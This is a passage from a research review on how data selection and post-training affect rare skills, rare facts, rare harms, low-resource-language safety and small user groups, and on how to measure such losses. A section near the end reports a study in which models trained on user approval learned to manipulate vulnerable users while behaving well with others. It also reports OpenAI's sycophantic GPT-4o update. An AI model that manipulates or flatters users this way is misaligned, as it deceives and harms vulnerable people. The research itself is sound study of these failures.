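The first term is the chance that no response falls in the rare set. The other two subtract the cases in which all the responses are correct or all are wrong, because those produce no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the resulting probability is 48% for two responses, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 7.5% for 128. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large ones because they usually include the rare solution. It is highest of these four at eight, and groups of about that size are common. Because a model's probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of the solutions in the group tends to lower the probability of those that weren't sampled.

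F-GRPO multiplies each prompt's advantages by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X is the number of correct responses out of N and γ is usually 0.5. With eight responses and γ at 0.5, a prompt with one correct response gets a weight of 0.94 and a prompt with seven gets 0.35. This is reweighting by a utility score, but it gives more weight to prompts that the model usually fails. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. The training data were mathematical, and the tests outside mathematics cover science questions, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable constraints.

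| Training, 8 responses per prompt | Maths, 1 attempt | Maths, 256 | Other tests, 1 attempt | Other tests, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO with smaller updates | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| Reward for unlikely solutions | 37.1 | 69.1 | 18.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

The main result, in the first two rows, is that ordinary training more than tripled the share of maths problems solved in one attempt but increased the number that the model failed to solve in 256 attempts. On the other tests, the share solved in 256 attempts fell by almost 15 points. F-GRPO recovered nearly all of the loss in maths and about half on the other tests. Much of the recovery in maths may come from changing the model less, because smaller updates achieved most of it. That explanation fits the other tests less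 well. Across three models and three training algorithms, the weighting raised the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts in every case and never lowered average maths accuracy in one attempt.

A chatbot user who sends a single request doesn't see 256 attempts, so losing an unusual proof does them no harm if the model can still produce a standard one. The maze experiment in the same paper is closer to the question of unusual requests, because each maze had exactly one solution that counted, and a model that lost it could no longer solve the maze. Ordinary GRPO reduced the range of mazes that the model could solve with many attempts. Depending on the group size, the model trained with GRPO ended up solving 66–76% of mazes at the first attempt, compared with 74–94% for F-GRPO.

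This work covers rare solutions to mathematics problems and mazes, not unusual people or everyday requests. The analysis assumes that each response is either right or wrong and that a program can check which. But a reward model scoring responses to an unusual request gives graded and sometimes mistaken rewards. Plyusov and colleagues also present their theory as describing one mechanism, not a general rule.

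### Does post-training suppress rare knowledge?

Unusual requests often depend on obscure facts. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the ways models handle these facts badly. In one study they cite, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. They also argue that reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common topics, and that preference training therefore teaches a model to hedge on obscure questions or give generic answers. If that is right, alignment data with little variety could make a model worse at answering questions about rare facts it learned in pretraining.

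For this claim, Badhe and colleagues mostly cite general studies of preference training and instruction tuning, not tests of rare facts. Newer experiments support part of the claim. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. Gemma 3 27B gave the right area for 88 of them before instruction tuning and 59 afterwards. The form of the question didn't explain the gap, since the tuned model got 58 right when it completed the same unfinished sentences as the untuned model.

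The loss varied widely between models. It was 35 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but only 8 for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, so it seems to depend on how a developer does the tuning. It also varied with the kind of fact. In the researchers' full system, the original Gemma 3 27B scored 0.820 on areas and the tuned version scored 0.617, but on which countries share a border they scored 0.958 and 0.946. The loss looks heavier for obscure facts, though areas are also harder to get right because the answer must be within 5%. Khalil and Mourad compared finished models, whose tuning differed in many ways, so their results don't isolate the effect of data selection.

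The missing facts may still be in the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models had stored facts from the least viewed fifth of its sampled Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from the most viewed fifth, but had more trouble recalling them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect preference training to affect recall more than storage. Direct Preference Optimization limits how far the best solution can move from the reference model, which under a mild assumption also limits how much stored knowledge can change. Training far past that solution removes this limit. The factual-recall experiment in *Beyond Reasoning* is stronger evidence against the survey's claim, because reinforcement learning made seldom-recalled facts easier to recall. So post-training can make rare facts harder or easier to recall, probably depending on what it rewards.

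*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on selection itself. The "alignment tax" is the general ability a model loses during preference training. The paper's method, BALIGN, scores each comparison for risk and keeps the 5% with the lowest scores. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on comparisons about harmlessness. General ability is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

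| Training data | General ability | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All comparisons | 71.44 | 53.92 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| BALIGN 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

With Llama, BALIGN preserved 4.49 points more general ability than training on all the data. Training on a random 5% preserved 4.34 points more, so almost all of BALIGN's advantage came from using less data, and only 0.15 points came from its selection score. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score accounted for 0.57 points of a 1.36-point advantage. The score helped Llama mainly in preference accuracy, where BALIGN beat the random subset by 3.8 points.

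Selective DPO, the method from Gao and colleagues that keeps the comparisons that are easiest for models, gave no protection against forgetting. It left Llama's general ability at 71.45, which is 4.33 points below the random subset and no better than training on all the data. A poorly chosen selection score can therefore cause as much forgetting with a twentieth of the comparisons as training on the full set would.

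None of these tests measures rare facts separately. BALIGN's risk score might also work against unusual preferences. It penalises comparisons in which the two responses differ greatly in length or the original model strongly favours either response. If someone chose a two-line answer over a page-long one, that comparison would be penalised for the difference in length, and again if the model gave the short answer a low probability. A third part of the score favours comparisons whose vocabulary differs from that of ordinary benchmark questions, which could help unusual requests. Kim and colleagues don't report whose comparisons, or which kinds of request, made up the 5% they kept.

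## Do rare harms lose coverage?

Safety datasets cover many kinds of harm, often with few examples of each, so selection can easily remove every example of a rare harm. In recent studies, models trained on well-chosen subsets of safety data have been about as safe as models trained on the full sets, and usually safer than models trained on random subsets. But the main results are averages over whole tests, not broken down by type of harm, so they can't show whether a model became less safe on the rarest harms.

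### Small safety sets that work well on average

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, selected safety data for models that customers would later fine-tune on their own examples, some of them harmful. They learn a list of weights w, one for each safety example, by choosing w to minimise

f(θ*(w) − α∇h(θ*(w)))

Here θ*(w) is the model's parameters after training with those weights, h is the loss on harmful answers to 200 prompts, and f is the loss on safe answers to the same prompts. Subtracting α∇h moves the model a small step towards giving the harmful answers. An example gets a high weight if training on it helps the model keep giving safe answers after that step.

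The researchers kept 5,000 of the 11,604 examples in BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with answers. They then fine-tuned each model on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful data. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Model | Full set | Random 5,000 | Selected 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
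| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.1 | 61.6 | 57.6 |

Having less data made every model less safe. Selecting by score made up for all of the lost safety on Llama, most of it on Gemma and about half on Qwen.

Liu and colleagues published only the overall rate of unsafe answers, though they could apparently have reported it by category, since the classifier that judged the answers also sorted them into categories such as violence. The overall rate is a poor guide to coverage, because it barely changed when they cut the number of target prompts from 200 to 5, too few to include most kinds of harm. Llama's unsafe rate was 62.4% with 5 target prompts, 61.3% with 200 and 63.3% with 500.

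The researchers also tested TaskVary, an earlier method that keeps the safety examples least similar to the customer's data. Llama's unsafe rate was 78.2% with TaskVary, 13 percentage points higher than with a random subset of the same size. This is direct evidence that a badly chosen selection score can make a model less safe, although the test covered harmful prompts in general rather than rare harms specifically.

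Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contain nothing harmful. To prevent this, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added one safety example for every hundred examples of an ordinary task such as maths or translation, or roughly 70 to 100 in all. It scored each safety example by comparing two responses to the same harmful request, one from the safety dataset and one from the model itself. The score uses the model's internal activity to measure how much each response resembles a typical refusal, and it is high when the dataset's response refuses and the model's doesn't. This should favour rare harms that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

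The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on three safety tests, across seven tasks, with examples from either BeaverTails or Aegis, another public dataset.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Random | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 |
| Random refusals, balanced by harm category | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
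| Most typical refusals in each category | 31.1 | 6.8 | 27.7 | 7.7 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 |

Adding random BeaverTails examples almost tripled Llama's unsafe rate. Some BeaverTails responses answer the harmful question, so a random sample partly teaches the model to comply. The last three methods kept only refusals. On Llama, choosing refusals and balancing the categories accounts for 31 points of DataRx's 46-point advantage over random selection, and the score accounts for the other 14 or so. With Aegis, which seems cleaner, random examples already helped and the score added less.

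The third and fourth rows compare typical examples with varied ones. Both methods balance the harm categories, but one draws at random within each category and the other keeps the examples closest to the category's average. Keeping the typical examples made Llama and Qwen less safe by 0.8 to 5 points. On a third model, Mistral, it made no difference with Aegis and helped slightly with BeaverTails, so the evidence that atypical safety examples matter is weak. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding more Aegis examples sometimes made models less safe, and they suspect that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk. They report results only by task and by test, so readers can't tell whether this is right.

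### Selecting for variety

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (November 2026) select prompts for coverage directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the concept-based image method described earlier, to list the features active in each prompt. They count a feature as safety-related if it is active more often in safety data than in general data. They compare the odds of activation, so a rare feature can still get a high score. They then build the subset one prompt at a time, each time adding the prompt with the most new safety features per word.

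With 1,200 prompts, this method covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random subset. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring coverage of rare harms. But a feature counts as covered if a single prompt activates it, and one prompt may not be enough to change how a model behaves.

Li and colleagues tested whether variety improves safety by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 examples chosen in several ways. The six tests they report use either plain harmful requests or requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows average percentages of unsafe answers.

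| How the 1,200 examples were chosen | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| Fewest safety features | 3.7 | 22.7 | 13.2 |
| Most new safety features | 6.5 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Most new safety features per word | 3.0 | 14.7 | 8.9 |

The method in the third row reduced the overall unsafe rate by about two points compared with random selection, but increased the rate on plain requests by about half. It favoured long prompts, which tend to activate more features, and many of the long prompts were disguised requests. Plain requests aren't rare, but selection could make a model less safe on a rare harm in the same way.

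Correcting for length removed the problem. But the second row gives a reason to doubt that coverage of safety features kept the model safe. If it did, deliberately choosing the examples with the fewest features should have made the model less safe than choosing at random, and on average it didn't. Li and colleagues also chose training settings that made differences between datasets easy to see. With their usual settings and 2,400 examples from another dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, the unsafe rate was 2.1% with selection and 2.3% without.

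Li and colleagues' final dataset pairs 1,200 selected safety prompts with 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful, to discourage needless refusals. Training Qwen3.5 9B on this dataset instead of the full 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge cut needless refusals from 40.4% to 15.9%, but raised unsafe answers from 2.8% to 9.7%. The combined score favoured the small dataset, and many developers would accept that tradeoff. It may be a bad one for a rare and severe harm, because the combined score gives every dangerous answer the same weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small dataset may leave "certain extreme scenarios" undercovered.

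### The gap between languages

Researchers have measured safety group by group for only one kind of rarity, language, and the differences are large. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the text, 78.9% in languages with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

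In that last group, the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests, so overall they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5, which refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. That looks more like general confusion than detection of harm. A refusal rate for harmful requests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for harmless ones.

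The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In January 2026, Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a somewhat newer commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. These figures are rough because Faruna used 14 prompts per language, so each prompt changes a rate by about seven points. The English prompts were also worded more bluntly than the others. The scoring relied on English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal written in Igala as a failure to refuse.

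*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds the same pattern across many models and languages. It also describes harms that translated English tests miss. In one study, a model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. An English safety dataset is unlikely to contain questions about those products, however carefully a developer selects from it.

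### Missing data, selection or a failure to act?

Aziz and colleagues found that the gap often exists even though models understand harmful requests in these languages. They used examples from ten high-resource languages to find a signal of harmfulness in the models' internal activity. This signal usually distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages too, even where the models went on to answer the harmful ones. However, it was weaker in those languages, often too weak to lead to a refusal.

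They then corrected for the weaker signal while the model was running, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. With the correction, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones in the six low-resource languages. If 64 examples can make so much difference, deleting the last few dozen safety examples in a language could make a model noticeably less safe in that language. But the correction didn't retrain the model, so the same examples might have a larger or smaller effect as training data.

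Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the difference inside a model between harmful and safe English prompts reappears in each language. The share was under 10% for most combinations of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

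The two findings are partly compatible, because a weak signal can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But for some combinations of language and model, including Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction from the English one, which doesn't fit with the signal transferring at all. They compared each language with English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, and the prompts also differed. The result may therefore depend on which languages are used to define the signal. Neither study justifies assuming that a model recognises harm in every language.

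Missing data can still cause a failure to act. A model might learn in pretraining what a question about poison means in Yoruba, but learn when to refuse from safety examples that are nearly all in English. Lemofouet and colleagues name uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of preference data from native speakers among the main causes of the gap. They don't list data selection, but filters that remove minority-language text may cause part of the pretraining shortage.

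From high-resource to low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell by 24 points for Gemma 2, 51 for Llama 3.1 and 57 for Qwen2.5. All three developers had access to much the same web, so a shortage of web text can't be the whole explanation. The differences between the models must come partly from what each developer collected, kept and did in training, and selection is only one of those possibilities.

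In some cases, selection has clearly helped speakers of these languages. The review cites a study of preference data translated into Hindi, in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, researchers trained multilingual models to copy a stronger model's refusals. Training on all of its responses raised the rate of successful attacks by up to 16.6 points, and removing the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage. Machine translation and copied answers both introduce errors, so filtering out those errors can help speakers of a small language more than a larger dataset would.

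A filter's effect on a language depends on whether its score works in that language. DataRx scores a response by how closely it resembles a set of reference refusals. It should favour safety examples in Yoruba, because models often fail to refuse harmful requests in that language. But if the references are in English and the model represents Yoruba refusals differently, as the results from Oppong and colleagues suggest it might, the score could rank the most useful examples low. None of these studies trained models on selected and random subsets of the same multilingual safety data and then compared refusals by language, so the gap in refusals between languages is consistent with harm from selection but isn't evidence of it.

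### When user approval is the utility score

A utility score can also fail a small group by measuring the wrong thing. Chatbot developers can use user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, to decide which responses to reinforce. Most ratings come from people in ordinary situations, for whom a pleasing answer is usually also a good one. But for someone who is delusional or wants encouragement to stop taking medication, a pleasing answer can be a bad one.

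In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were vulnerable, meaning they rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

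Some invented approval rates show why 2% can be enough:

| The model's behaviour | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate with everyone | 80% | 60% | 79.6% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 50% | 90% | 50.8% |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The majority's ratings would protect the minority if the model had to treat everyone alike. Once the model can tell the groups apart, those ratings no longer limit how it treats the minority, and the third strategy earns the highest average. Its advantage is only 0.6 points, but that can still be enough for training to select it.

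Giving vulnerable users' examples more weight, the usual remedy for a neglected group, would backfire here because their ratings reward behaviour that harms them. If each of their ratings counted ten times, the advantage of manipulating them would grow from 0.6 points to about 5. The data already covers these users, and more of the same ratings would reinforce the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also tried using other language models to filter harmful responses out of the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The study provides experimental evidence that optimising for approval can harm a small group while other users notice nothing. But the users were simulated and designed to reward manipulation, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people would be affected.

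Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model was too eager to please, and that it not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

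The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

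This is good evidence that approval ratings and average test scores can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings themselves, because OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish separate results for each. Its account also includes no measurement of whether vulnerable users fared worse than others.

### How rare a crisis can be

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change.

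These cases make up an even smaller share of messages. About 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.05% contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a developer drew 260,000 preference comparisons, about as many as Olmo 3's Instruct models used, at random from messages with the same rates. Around 26 would involve psychosis or mania. If the developer then kept a random 5% of the comparisons, one or two of the 26 would remain on average, with about a 26% chance that none would. Selecting by a score that ranked these comparisons even slightly below average would raise that chance.

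Even if the model went from handling all of those messages well to handling them all badly, its overall success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

Developers can write examples and tests for these cases rather than leave coverage to chance. OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians on an update to GPT-5 and tested it on deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. By OpenAI's automated scoring, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27% of them and the updated version in 92%. The earlier score shows how badly a capable model can do on rare, serious conversations. Data selection may have removed relevant examples, but the score is equally consistent with nobody having written them yet.

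## How can the loss be measured when the affected group is small?

Suppose data selection raises a model's failure rate from 5% to 25% for 1% of its users and makes no difference to anyone else. The overall failure rate rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points, from 5.0% to 5.2%, which most developers would attribute to chance. To detect the loss, a developer needs enough test prompts from the affected group and a way of scoring answers that works for that group.

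### Ruling out a rare failure

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, it passes n independent prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Fifty clean answers rule out only failure rates above 6%. Ruling out rates above 0.15% takes about 2,000 clean answers, and a single failure among the 2,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.24%. The prompts behind these answers must all come from the affected group. If the group sends 1% of all prompts, a developer who samples at random needs about 200,000 prompts to collect 2,000 from the group.

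*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers 0.1% of such prompts harmfully has a 59% chance of passing all 520. If we initially consider harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, passing every prompt lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%. After auditing eight test suites, Kaur concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

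The usual error bars are misleading when the group is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width when a model passes every question. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which puts the failure rate between 0% and about 7% for a model that passes 50 questions out of 50.

### Comparing two models on a small group

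To find out whether selection did harm, a developer can give the same prompts to a model trained on the scored subset and one trained on a random subset. Prompts that both models pass or both fail carry no information about which is better. The number of prompts needed is therefore about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / δ² ≈ 7.85 d / δ²

where d is the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails and δ is the difference between the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this approximation to check claimed improvements in answering questions about videos.

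Suppose the random-subset model fails on 5% of the group's prompts, and both models fail on 3%. For the last column, suppose also that the group sends 1% of all prompts.

| Scored model's failure rate | d | Prompts needed from the group | Random prompts needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 47 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 9% | 280 | 28,000 |
| 7% | 6% | 1,180 | 118,000 |

Forty-seven prompts are therefore enough to detect a disastrous loss, but not a moderate one. A developer who looked only at the overall failure rate would need about 82,000 prompts to detect even the disastrous loss, if exactly one model fails on 4% of everyone else's prompts.

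The approximation is rough when the models differ on only a few prompts. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, uses an exact calculation for 50 pairs of prompts. If 15 of the pairs get different results, about 84% of those 15 must differ in the same direction for the test to detect a difference reliably, which is a gap of about 20 percentage points across all 50 pairs.

When prompts are scarce, collecting several answers to each one makes the measurement more precise, up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because the 198 questions are still a small sample of what people might ask. Repetition also makes the verdict on each prompt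 more reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts.

Translating the same prompts into more languages adds less information than writing the same number of new prompts. Miller examined a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. After allowing for the similarity between versions of a question, the standard error was 1.9 times the value from the usual formula, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

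### What each measure can miss

The table shows how the opening example would look on five measures, assuming that every other group has a constant failure rate of 5%.

| Measure | Before | After | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 5.0% | 5.2% | Almost any loss in a small group |
| Failure rate of the named group | 5% | 25% | Groups without a label, and smaller groups within the named one |
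| Worst-group accuracy | 95% | 75% | Losses in every group except the worst |
| Failure rate on the worst tenth of prompts | 50% | 52% | Whose prompts got worse |
| Gap between paired prompts in two dialects | 0 points | 20 points | Requests that have no counterpart in the other dialect |

Worst-group accuracy would not have changed if some other group had already been at 70%. It is also biased downward when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, with 50 test prompts per group, the worst group will score about 81% on average by chance alone. A developer can correct for this by using one set of prompts to find the worst group and a fresh set to measure it.

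Bukharin and colleagues compared QDIT with quality selection using the worst-tenth average, which needs no group labels. This makes it useful for unusual requests, which may have nothing in common except that the model handles them badly. But it mixes a rare group's failures with everyone else's. In the example, the worst tenth contains all the failures, and the group's extra failures add only two points.

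Paired prompts make the same request in different languages or dialects, so a difference in topics can't explain a gap between the results. The gap may still exist because the group's data was scarce before selection. The effect of selection is therefore the gap in the model trained on data selected by score, minus the gap in the model trained on a random subset. Paired prompts leave out questions that only one community asks, such as the Hausa questions about toxic local products.

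Groups that nobody has labelled are the hardest to protect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for attributes that influence a model's decisions but aren't mentioned in its output. The search used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs per test and detected 52 biases, averaging 3.4 points. Only 35 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so this kind of search is better for finding groups to test than for establishing whether a model harms them.

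Disagreements between annotators can also suggest groups, if enough people rate each item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried every possible grouping of the annotators in two datasets with about five ratings per comment. For some comments, no grouping explained the split in opinion. They suspect that those few annotators included nobody from the relevant group, and they estimate that reliably attributing disagreement to a group takes up to 20 annotators per comment. They also warn that opposite effects can cancel out when researchers pool comments. Similarly, if a model got worse at answering a group's medical questions and better at its small talk, its average for that group could stay the same.

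### When the scores themselves are wrong

Developers often use a language model to grade the answers because expert speakers of a small language are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that these judges are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should validate both the judge and its instructions in each language.

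Some invented error rates show how a weak judge can conceal a loss. Suppose the judge catches 95% of bad answers in English and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, while in a small language it catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. If the true failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the measured rate rises from 6.7% to 25.3% in English but only from 22% to 30% in the small language. A 20-point loss looks like an 8-point one. If native speakers grade a sample, the developer can estimate the judge's error rates and recover the true rate:

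true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models' outputs, which may not be true if the judge favours one model's writing style.

Human and automatic grades can differ a great deal. In *M-DaQ*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on selected multilingual instructions with one trained on the full set. An automatic judge gave the first model an average win rate of 60.2% on one test across 18 languages. Human experts gave it 78.0% across six of those languages, ranging from 58% for Greek to 94% for Korean. The difference in languages may explain part of the gap. These win rates count ties as wins, so 50% doesn't mean the two models are equal.

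A bias score can improve without the model becoming fairer. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested ten models on sentences that either match a stereotype or contradict it, in English and in machine translations into seven languages. A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference, and a higher score means it favours the stereotype. The average score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. In Swahili it was 0.505, compared with 0.536 in English, which makes the models look almost unbiased.

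An average can approach 0.5 because opposite preferences cancel. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.5, though both are 0.1 from neutral. Kumar found that scores on individual items generally stayed about as far from 0.5 in the other languages as in English, except in Hindi, where longer sentences diluted the measure. An item's English score also correlated much more weakly with its translated score (0.23) than with the score of a reworded English version (0.48). The models may have learned different associations in each language, or translation may change what the items express. Kumar could not tell which, and under either explanation the lower average doesn't show that a model is fairer.

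Rewording the English items moved a model's average by about 0.008, which gives a rough minimum for a meaningful change. The test had about 360 items per language, but reliably detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 850.

### Auditing the data before training

A developer can find some problems before training by comparing the selected subset with what a random draw would have kept. The numbers in this table are invented. The developer keeps 10,000 of 100,000 examples and then weights them by quality. Figures in brackets are the averages expected from random selection.

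| Group | Examples in pool | Examples kept | Retention rate | Effective sample size | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 96,000 | 9,790 (9,600) | 10.2% | 9,100 | 380 of 400 (400) |
| Dialect A | 2,000 | 40 (200) | 2.0% | 40 | 9 of 50 (49) |
| Language B | 1,800 | 162 (180) | 9.0% | 54 | 31 of 45 (44) |
| Medical emergencies | 200 | 8 (20) | 4.0% | 8 | 5 of 20 (13) |

The retention rate is enough to identify the problem with Dialect A. The problem with the emergencies is less obvious because the numbers are so small, but only about one random draw in 700 would keep eight or fewer emergencies. Even a random draw would miss about seven of the 20 types of emergency, so the developer may want to exempt emergencies from selection.

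Language B has a nearly normal retention rate, but 150 of the 162 examples kept have a weight of 0.1 and only 12 have a weight of 1. Its effective sample size, the amount of independent evidence left after weighting, is a third of the number kept. Its coverage, counted here as the number of topics with at least one example left, has also fallen by more than random selection would explain.

The audit should start from the earliest version of the data that still exists, because losses from successive filters multiply. If three filters in a row each retain a group at 70% of the average rate, the group ends up with about a third of its original share, even though no single step would look alarming.

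An audit can still miss harm because a method can keep plenty of examples from a group but choose the ones the model learns least from, as the Waterbirds controls showed. The counts are also unreliable when the labels are poor, as they are for African American English. Native speakers should therefore read a sample of both the deleted and the kept examples.

### An experiment that isolates selection

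The clearest test starts with one pool and trains the same model on subsets of the same size, for the same number of steps. One subset comes from the utility score and another from a random draw. A third, the matched subset, takes the same number of examples from each group as the scored subset but chooses them at random within the group. The developer tests every model on held-out prompts from each group and splits the result:

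scored − random = (scored − matched) + (matched − random)

The first bracket is the effect of selecting examples by score within each group, and the second is the effect of how many examples were kept from each group. A model trained on the full pool shows how much of the remaining loss comes from having less data. If that model also does badly on the small group, selection from this pool can't be the only cause.

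Each comparison needs several random draws and training runs. Suppose accuracy on the group varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs of each kind, a developer could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points or more, and with ten runs of each, about 4 points or more. More test prompts wouldn't reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

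The developer should also choose the groups and measures in advance. With 20 independent groups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. *Qistas* applies Holm's procedure, a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons.

The main comparison in *M-DaQ* lacks a random baseline. Zhao and colleagues tested many languages, but they compared the selected data with the full 52,000 examples, so some of the gain may come from using less data.

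### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how close each test prompt comes to causing one. They measure the probability p that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if most of the answers are harmless, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

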